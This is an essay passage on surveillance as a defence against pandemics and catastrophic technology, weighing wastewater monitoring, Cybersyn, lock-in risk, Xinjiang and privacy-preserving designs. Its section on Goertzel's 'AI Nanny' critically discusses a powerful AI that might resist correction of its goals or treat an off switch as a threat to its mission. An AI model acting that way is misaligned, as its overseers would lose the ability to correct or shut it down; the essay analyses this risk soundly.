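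In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how much this would cost. They compared sequencing data from earlier studies with the number of people infected at the time, then calculated how much sequencing a site would need to find 100 fragments of a virus. The ranges below reflect differences between those studies.

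| Virus and method | Yearly cost per site to detect it once 1 per cent have caught it | Once 0.01 per cent have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, sequencing everything | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| COVID-19 virus, sequencing everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, with probes that pick it out | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

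In a city of a million people, 0.01 per cent is 100 infections and 1 per cent is 10,000. If infections double every three days, the more sensitive system gives 20 days' more warning. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, that system is affordable only with probes, which engineers have to design for particular viruses they already know about. Grimm and colleagues warn that using probes may make it harder to find an unexpected virus.

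Testing sewage from aircraft may make viruses cheaper to detect. The human viruses in it are less diluted than those in city sewage, which travels through miles of pipes full of bacteria. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they were typically about 13 times as abundant in pooled aircraft waste at Boston's airport as in the city's sewage. When one person in 1,000 is infected, that would cut the cost of the sequencing needed to detect the COVID-19 virus in a sample from about $1,000 to $75. However, the result comes from four days of samples at one airport. Aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people than a city's sewage does, so it may miss rare infections.

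Testing travellers can still provide early information. dpa-AFX's *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026) reports that the American airport programme, which tests volunteers arriving from abroad, published the first two genetic sequences of a new flu strain seven days before anyone else published one. The model in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* suggests that testing aircraft wastewater at 10 to 20 well-placed airports could give the world a useful early warning, and that adding many more airports would help little. But *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics* simulated the start of COVID-19 and found that testing incoming aircraft at foreign airports would have been very unlikely to detect the virus by the date doctors in Wuhan did.

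Laboratory work uses up some of the warning time. SecureBio (2026), a research organization that sequences American sewage with several partners, reports that its fastest alert so far came seven days after sampling. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in that time, and the contact tracers who had ten days to act now have three. SecureBio thinks it can cut the delay to five days and eventually to three.

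Sewage monitoring can be very sensitive. The same network detected a single case of measles among more than a million people, although SecureBio points out that nobody has counted the cases it missed. In Oregon, researchers tested preserved sewage from an area where many people avoid doctors, and found measles in samples collected about ten weeks before the first reported cases, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. Nobody had tested the samples when they were collected, and the outbreak took 15 weeks to stop.

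Other results show how such systems fail. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* describes a test that missed a strain responsible for 5 to 10 per cent of American measles cases in 2025. A detector can also be too sensitive to work as an alarm. O'Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, reports that 98.3 per cent of air samples contained the COVID-19 virus. A result that is nearly always positive can't reveal a new wave, although sequencing the samples could still identify a new variant.

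Governments also have to keep paying for monitoring during years when nothing happens. The American sewage monitoring network covers 147 million people, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. In Sweden, by contrast, monitoring will be a legal duty by July 2027 and will cost the state less than half a krona per inhabitant a year, according to Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige*.

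### Feedback, delay and Ashby's law

Control engineers use the idea of feedback to explain why good information doesn't always help. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the desired one, and turns the heating on or off. This feedback loop works badly when the measurement is out of date.

Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too hot and the water takes two minutes to travel from the tap. Someone who adjusts the tap every minute by the full error they feel will correct for the same hot water twice. The temperature will then keep swinging between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold, in a cycle that lasts six minutes. If they correct by only a quarter of the error each time, the water will be within about one degree of the right temperature in six minutes. So when information arrives late, a controller has to make smaller corrections to avoid overshooting.

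Mild measures are risky in an epidemic because infections keep growing while officials wait to see whether the last measure worked. COVID-19 deaths typically occur about three weeks after infection, so a government that waits for deaths to rise is responding to infections from three weeks ago. If infections double every three days, there are now 128 times as many. Testing sewage helps mainly by shortening this delay.

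Even a controller with instant information can lack a suitable response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved what he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces *D* possible disturbances, a controller has *R* possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then, whatever the controller does, the number of possible outcomes is at least

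*D* / *R*.

If a controller faces 100 possible disturbances and has 20 responses, there will be at least five different outcomes. To guarantee a single good outcome, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Better sensors help it choose among its responses but do not give it new ones.

Control is often easier than the law suggests, because the law assumes that each disturbance needs a separate response. Masks and filtered air, for example, work against many airborne viruses. But people trying to cause harm can look for a disturbance that no existing response covers. A system that must stop every dangerous invention would therefore need to develop new responses about as fast as other people develop new dangers.

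### Can a central controller know enough?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never reaches a central planner. It consists of facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is unreliable. These facts are scattered among millions of people and constantly change. Hayek thought prices coordinated people's decisions better than a planner could. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

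Some socialist economists replied that computers would remove the problem. Oskar Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve in under a second the equations that markets solve slowly by trial and error. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that planning a whole economy had become computationally feasible. Modern sensors strengthen this reply because they record local facts without anyone having to report them. Sewage monitoring in Oregon, for example, detected measles virus from people who were avoiding doctors.

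Hayek's defenders answer that calculation was never the main difficulty. People often don't know what they would do in a new situation until they are in it, so no sensor can record their choices beforehand. They may also mislead a planner whose decisions affect them. This makes Hayek's argument stronger against central control than against central detection. A laboratory can find a virus in a city's sewage without knowing anything about the city. But somebody still has to persuade particular families to stay at home, and Foege needed missionaries who knew the villages.

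Prices would not solve this problem either, because they respond to shortages that buyers and sellers notice, and nobody earns much by preventing an epidemic that would mostly have harmed strangers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that nobody fully anticipates, and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. People on the spot need the freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. Perrow thought no organization could provide both, and that adding safety devices often made a system more complex.

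Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organizations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run such systems with very few accidents. They credited training, backups, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Modern computers can also monitor thousands of components at once and shut down a failing one faster than a person could. Commercial flying has become much safer since 1984, even though aircraft now contain far more software.

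The same software can cause new accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic safety system responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Airlines and regulators learned from these crashes, as they had from earlier ones. No such record would exist for a system that manages the whole world. Connecting its alarms directly to its responses would also leave no time for a person to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did.

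### Project Cybersyn

Chile made the best-known attempt to manage a national economy by computer. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing many companies, and the engineer Fernando Flores invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. Beer knew Ashby's law well and did not want the government to make every decision. In the system he designed, called Project Cybersyn, a computer would check each factory's production for unusual changes and warn the factory first. The warning would go to a higher level only if the factory's managers failed to fix the problem within a set time.

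The project had four parts. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over wires, linked factories to Santiago. Statistical software on a mainframe computer checked the production figures for early signs of trouble. A simulator was meant to show how policies would affect the economy, but ministers never relied on it. The last part was an operations room with seven chairs and wall displays. Designers drew many of the charts for the displays by hand. The team built a working prototype, but the government never ran the economy from it.

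The project's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and threatened to cut off food and fuel. The government used the telex network to learn which roads were open, where supplies were running out, and which trucks were still available. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes some 2,000 messages a day. With about 200 trucks, officials kept essential goods moving, though the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into the cabinet.

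The network helped because it let people share local facts quickly. Prediction contributed very little. The statistical software often received its data late, and in one case it warned a cement factory of a coal shortage several days after the manager had gone to the mine and solved the problem. By May 1973 only about a quarter of the nationalized companies were even partly connected. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody knows how well a finished version would have worked. Today's computers would have removed the processing delay, but they would not have settled the political conflict with the truck owners.

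### The AI Nanny

Beer left most decisions to factory managers, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed giving far more control to a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge number of robots. The AI would block technologies that threatened its mission and help to end disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inclined not to change its goals, raise its own intelligence quickly, or do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, by which time people would have learned how to build one safely.

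Goertzel bases the case on five premises:

1. Nobody can halt the advance of technology.
2. Technology lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor this danger themselves.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably benefits humanity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

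The first two premises resemble Bostrom's reasons for fearing a black ball. The fourth is the most doubtful. *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a superintelligent AI friendly. Goertzel replies that keeping an AI's goals stable is much harder if it keeps redesigning itself, which the Nanny would not do. That difference is real, but the Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, and it would have enough power to stop anyone from correcting them.

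Goertzel also expected advanced AI to have goals that its designers wrote explicitly. He conceded that it might be harder to control if its designers only weakly understood how it worked. Today's leading systems are much closer to that case.

Even explicit goals could conflict. An off switch that the Nanny could not disable might count as a technology that threatened its mission. The instruction to respect what most people would want offers some protection, but the Nanny would have to predict their opinion of inventions they had never seen. Hayek's defenders would point out that people may not yet know their own opinion. Goertzel proposes making the Nanny open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals, but admits that the Nanny could misunderstand this instruction too.

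The risk of failure would also accumulate over the plan's 200 years. If the Nanny had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, the chance over two centuries would be 18 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be 87 per cent. Goertzel doesn't claim that the plan is safe, but argues that it may still be better than leaving dangerous technology uncontrolled. He calls it odious and says he wants people to look for alternatives.

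### Anticipation or resilience?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies put too much effort into preventing dangers they cannot foresee. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing harm, with resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it. He favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and can predict it reliably. For other dangers, he thought they should mostly keep general resources, such as money, knowledge and skilled people, which they can use against whatever happens. Money already spent on preventing the wrong disaster cannot be used to respond to a different one.

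In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence. They consider resilience the most neglected.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to powerful AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint and could fail after one discovery that made training cheaper. They estimate that restrictions delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. They prefer the approach taken in computer security, where programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and defenders have used them to repair their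 systems. They admit that the early years of the internet were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding, and cooperation between many agencies and local organizations, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree. The proposed cut to the American sewage network fits this explanation.

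Their contrast is less sharp in biology, where the measures they recommend include screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These are forms of monitoring at chokepoints, which Wildavsky would have called anticipation. The computer security example also concerns damage that people could survive and repair, unlike extinction.

Resilience can still make extinction less likely, by keeping a catastrophe from becoming global or by helping some people survive it. This would help little against a hostile AI that kept attacking the survivors.

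Resilience also makes pandemic warnings more useful. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others about four days later, so cases double every three days. If better ventilation and masks cut transmission by 40 per cent, each person infects 1.5 others and the doubling time rises to nearly seven days. Contact tracers who learn of the outbreak at 100 infections then have about 23 days before it reaches 1,000, instead of ten. If laboratory testing takes seven of those days, they have 16 left instead of three.

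## Could the monitoring system itself become a catastrophe?

A system that could stop almost any attack could also stop almost any rebellion. If its operators became tyrants, or tyrants took it over, the result could be lock-in, a political order so secure that nobody can change or remove it. Because a permanent tyranny may be an existential catastrophe, the system has to remove more risk than it adds.

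### Why dictatorships have ended so far

Dictatorships have usually ended because somebody was beyond the ruler's control. Opponents planned in secret, officers conspired, exiles organized abroad, foreign armies invaded, or the ruler died and a milder successor took over. East Germany's dictatorship fell even though it watched its people closely. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. But that year Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and the Soviet Union declined to send troops against the protesters in East Germany.

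AI could make secret opposition much harder. The political philosopher Chris Bertram points out in *Into the darkness?* (2026) that people who want to resist a government must find one another, argue and plan. AI could read those conversations as they happen and send the police. Even someone hiding a fugitive in a basement might give themselves away through the building's heating and electricity data. A ruler with such a system would also need far fewer than 280,000 helpers, so fewer people could refuse orders or leak documents.

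The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. Bertram adds that no habitable land remains outside the borders of states, so people could not found hidden communities as escaped slaves once did.

### Caplan's estimate

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian states have been short-lived mainly because of succession. Stalin's and Mao's successors were less fanatical and relaxed their rule. Caplan argued on the economics website Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or it will fall dangerously behind, but that what they learn weakens their belief in the system.

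Caplan considers movement towards world government the main political danger, because a totalitarian world government would have no other countries to keep up with. He considers any invention that solves the succession problem the main technological danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, his worries include better surveillance and longer lives for leaders.

Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. That is about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork.

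*Stable totalitarianism* describes this outcome as less pressing than some other risks because it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But a global authority with universal surveillance would already have completed many of these steps before a tyrant took control of it. Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow experiments that could show people a better way to live.

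### The break-even sum

Suppose a monitoring system would halve a 2 per cent risk of extinction over the next century. If it adds more than 1 percentage point of risk of an equally bad lock-in, it does more harm than good.

More generally, let *r* be the original risk, *k* the share of it that the system removes, *L* the added probability of lock-in, and *v* how bad lock-in is compared with extinction. The system is worth having, on these considerations alone, only if

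*L* < *k* × *r* / *v*.

In this example, someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction (*v* = 0.5) could accept up to 2 points of added risk, while someone who thinks endless misery is twice as bad as extinction could accept only half a point.

The answer also depends on the size of the original risk, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about. Superforecasters put it at 1 per cent by 2100, and experts put it at 6 per cent. A system that halved this risk would do net harm if it added more than 0.5 percentage points of lock-in risk if the superforecasters are right, or more than 3 points if the experts are. Caplan estimates the risk of lock-in at about 0.5 per cent a century, so a superforecaster who accepted his estimate should reject a system that more than doubled that risk.

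A risk of one percentage point over a century is about one chance in 10,000 each year. Nobody could show that an institution was that reliable. The United States Constitution, usually considered the oldest written national constitution still in force, is only 237 years old. But many takeovers would not be permanent. If tyrants had a 10 per cent chance of seizing the system within a century, the added risk would stay below one percentage point as long as fewer than one takeover in ten lasted forever. Rival states and places of refuge help to keep takeovers from becoming permanent, but a worldwide system would remove those safeguards.

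Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, which could reverse the sign of *L*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the careful project there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in which governments hastily build their own system, and that such a system has a 15 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The risk of lock-in is then 3 per cent. A careful system with a 2 per cent risk would lower it by one percentage point. This works only if the careful system's safeguards survive the crisis, because a frightened government that removed them would already have the surveillance equipment in place.

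### Would a world government create the dangers it was meant to prevent?

Another argument is that a world government would raise the total risk even if it took its protective mission seriously. It would have to stay in power to stop every dangerous inventor, so it would have reason to crush dissent and block harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents. Some of those inventions, such as cheap vaccines or better protective equipment, might have been defences against the next catastrophic invention.

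Such a government would also want powerful technology for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its own, and his High-tech Panopticon relies on AI to interpret what everyone does. The government might therefore develop some of the technologies it was set up to restrain.

A government with the power to solve a problem may still use that power badly. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels and polluting farms because the people who benefit are better organized than the people who pay. The Cato Institute expects voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, to be worse under a world government.

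This argument shows that total risk could rise, but it gives too little weight to the dangers of rivalry. During the Cold War, each side kept thousands of weapons ready to launch within minutes because it feared the other. A single government would have much less reason to do so, although it could still face a civil war. The argument is also weaker against narrow agreements, such as those allowing nuclear inspections, because governments can make them without creating a world state.

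### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp apply the idea of "response risk", a danger created by the response to another danger. They worry about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by suspending ordinary limits on their own power.

One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which underpins much of its present surveillance. Another is nuclear weapons, where the danger of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch an attack and to build a large system of military secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments could use more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster.

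The historical examples are stronger evidence than the disaster study. A country with weak institutions might both give its leaders sweeping powers and handle floods badly, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. But the Patriot Act and presidential launch authority show that emergency arrangements can last for decades.

Cremer and Kemp point out that the organizations most likely to build catastrophic technologies, such as militaries, powerful states and large technology firms, often control surveillance too. A system that watched ordinary people on behalf of these organizations could leave the largest sources of danger unwatched.

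Their remedy is more democratic control, partly because voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill many of them. They also want governments to consider banning dangerous technologies before turning to surveillance, and cite as a precedent the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon. Democracy is an imperfect safeguard, though. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by 98 votes to 1. Governments also gave up less in the weather treaty than they would by banning advanced AI, because rain-making had never been a very effective weapon.

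### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask what happens when governments claim to protect humanity rather than a particular country from its enemies. They fear that a global security elite, acting through existing international hierarchies, will decide what humanity needs. They point out that powerful states have already used violence in the name of humanity and civilization. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and pressing, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A policy of removing every risk has no obvious stopping point.

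Everyone would benefit from avoiding a collision with a large asteroid, but people can still disagree about the method. Pushing an asteroid moves its expected point of impact across the Earth's surface, so a mission that only partly succeeded could save one country and cause the asteroid to hit another. Whoever controlled the spacecraft would be making that choice for both countries.

Bostrom's proposal is more exposed to this objection than asteroid defence is. He says the global capacity his hypothesis calls for need not rely only on fully legitimate means. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, because his measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This answers the charge that Bostrom wants a Panopticon whatever the circumstances, but someone would still have to estimate the threat, and it might be the people who would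 gain power from a high estimate.

### Making people predictable

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods draw on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that totalitarian movements try to transform human nature. They argue that any attempt to end existential risk permanently by making people predictable and controllable would abolish politics, and they trace the logic of genocide to such attempts. They also ask how the authorities would distinguish someone who wants to kill everyone from someone who only writes or performs apocalyptic fantasies.

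Their historical claim is too broad. A company that checks who orders smallpox DNA makes one act harder and leaves its customers free to be unpredictable in every other way. The objection is stronger against a system that classifies everything people do. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that even an effective system, run by good people with democratic consent, would limit free thought and discourage people from being strange.

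There is some evidence that surveillance discourages lawful behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and most readers presumably had innocent reasons. Such caution could also reinforce itself, because if most people avoid unusual behaviour, monitoring software becomes more likely to flag the few who don't, which gives them another reason to conform.

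Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, criticizes governing by prediction and prevention on different grounds. He argues that images of human extinction can obscure the social conditions behind present disasters, such as capitalism's role in the climate crisis. This is a fair warning about priorities, though a government could study extinction and also tax carbon.

### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. After further persecution, she comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, oppressive surveillance would create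 more people who want to destroy civilization, and their existence would seem to justify more surveillance.

Ćirković offers the novel as a scenario and presents no data on how often this happens. Several of the best-known real cases do not fit the scenario. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, and Theodore Kaczynski lived in the United States. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire whose radical environmentalism has turned him against humanity.

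How much the effect matters depends on how many attackers the system stops. If it stops a share *q* of them, and repression multiplies their number by *m*, then more attackers get through than before whenever

*m* > 1 / (1 − *q*).

A system that stopped 66 per cent of attackers would make things worse if repression tripled their number. A system that stopped 99 per cent would still help unless repression multiplied the number of attackers by a hundred. The more attackers an oppressive system stops, therefore, the weaker this objection to it becomes. Ćirković's own recommendation, to limit totalitarianism and try to win back people it has radicalized, would be sensible however well the system worked.

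### Xinjiang

China's Xinjiang region has the closest existing example of preventive policing of a whole population. In 2014 attackers killed dozens of people at a railway station in Kunming and a market in Urumqi, and the government blamed militants from the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. The region's police then built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate.

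*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the police's phone app and found that the system treated many lawful habits as suspicious. These included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbours, and using WhatsApp or any of dozens of other internet tools.

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures, according to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning detention camps, and criminally detained another 706, for a total of 67 per cent of those flagged. Human review can greatly reduce false accusations, but only if reviewers are free to clear people. Officials in Xinjiang were under pressure to detain widely.

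The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training against extremism, and in 2019 it said that Xinjiang had gone nearly three years without a terrorist incident. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The platform may have prevented some attacks, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of detaining hundreds of thousands of people.

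Xinjiang does not prove that every monitoring system would end this way. The platform made it easier to choose whom to detain, but the government had decided on mass detention, which earlier dictatorships carried out with paper files. A refuge abroad also mattered. A Uyghur woman in the Netherlands helped get the leaked documents to journalists, which she could hardly have done under a world government that ran the same platform.

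### Salt Typhoon

People other than the operators can also misuse a surveillance system. Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap with a court order. By the end of 2024, American officials had found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into nine of these companies. China denies involvement.

The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign government could use that information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. Officials have not publicly established how many calls, if any, the hackers intercepted through the wiretap equipment. American officials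 then recommended encrypted messaging, which telephone wiretaps cannot read, although the FBI had complained for years that encryption obstructed its work.

Rules about who may use a monitoring system do not stop someone who breaks into it, and a worldwide system could be broken into at many points. If 200 national monitoring centres each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An intruder might steal recordings, frame an opponent or hide a real attacker. Turning this access into permanent rule would be much harder, so break-ins probably add more to the risk of ordinary abuse than to the risk of lock-in.

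### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can sometimes limit surveillance by refusing to provide the tools. Anthropic tried to do this in early 2026, when the Pentagon was already using its Claude models. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

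The Pentagon argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that the law and elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its role in defence work.

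Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

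Both sides have a reasonable concern. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change how its software behaves. But a supplier's refusal gives the public little protection if the government can punish the company or buy elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was about possible uses, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

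### Locking the system until it is needed

Bostrom's standby system would need the consent of several independent parties before anyone could switch it on, to limit the risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

Cryptographers know how to divide a key in this way. To let any two of five people recover the key, they can treat it as a number, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and give each person a different point on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and read off the key. One person alone can't learn anything about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, cryptographers use a curve that takes three points to determine.

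If each of the five keyholders had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be 0.9 per cent. But if one government appointed all five, or could threaten their families, they might all give in, and the chance would be close to 10 per cent. Honest keyholders could also make the same mistake. In the weeks after a terrible attack, all five might sincerely agree to switch the system on, much as 98 senators voted for the Patriot Act, and dividing the key does not ensure that anyone will later switch the system off.

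### Revealing only the answer to an agreed question

Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", which would give decision-makers only the information they legitimately need. The strictest form would reveal only the answer to one agreed question.

For example, three hospitals might want to know the total number of patients with an unusual infection without revealing their own numbers. The first has four patients. It adds a secret random number, say 5,000, and passes 5,004 to the second hospital. The second adds its seven patients and passes on 5,011, and the third adds two and returns 5,013. The first subtracts 5,000 and announces a total of 13. The second and third hospitals don't learn anyone else's number. The first and third could work out the second's if they colluded, but more elaborate methods prevent this.

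Similar techniques let a DNA company check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without showing the order to the screening service or seeing the list. They work well at chokepoints because the question is narrow and people can agree on it in advance.

The main abuse still possible with privacy-preserving monitoring is changing what the software searches for. Software that can privately check whether anyone is assembling a weapon could be set to check whether anyone is organizing a strike. Questions that look harmless can also reveal too much when combined. Someone who asks how many of a building's 50 residents visited a certain clinic, and then asks the same about 49 of them, learns whether the remaining resident went there. Designers can limit the number of questions or add small random errors to the answers, but a government that controls the rules can remove those protections.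 Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provable" to mean backed by very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

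He is somewhat encouraged that most existing systems are badly designed. Few have had much outside oversight or effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives. Designers could try all three. He is also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple seem to have done to individuals, although Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen. But Apple's customers can buy a different phone, courts can punish the company, and it has no police force. A worldwide surveillance authority might have none of these limits.

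Nielsen presents this as a goal and has not designed such a system. Engineers could perhaps prove that its software releases a recording only when certain conditions hold, but a later government could still replace the software or change the definition of "beneficial".

### Watching the watchers

The physicist and novelist David Brin proposed a different solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, so he wanted everyone to be able to use them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Officials in the second city would have to behave as if the public were watching.

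The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands to see someone's identity card, seeing the officer's card in return does not help that person much, because only the officer can make an arrest.

Bystanders' videos have sometimes helped hold officials to account. In 2020 a teenager filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and the video helped convict the officer of murder. But the conviction also required a prosecutor willing to bring charges and a court independent of the police. Under a dictatorship, people might see an unjust arrest and be unable to do anything about it.

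Brin's approach also leaves people exposed to one another. Stalkers could follow their victims, attackers could study how the police move, and an intolerant majority could find everyone who lived differently. Governments could make surveillance agencies more accountable without publishing all the camera footage. They could require each agency to report how many people it had investigated, on what grounds and with what result, and let outside inspectors check a random sample of cases. An agency that wanted to hide abuses would then have to falsify its records or leave some cases out of them.
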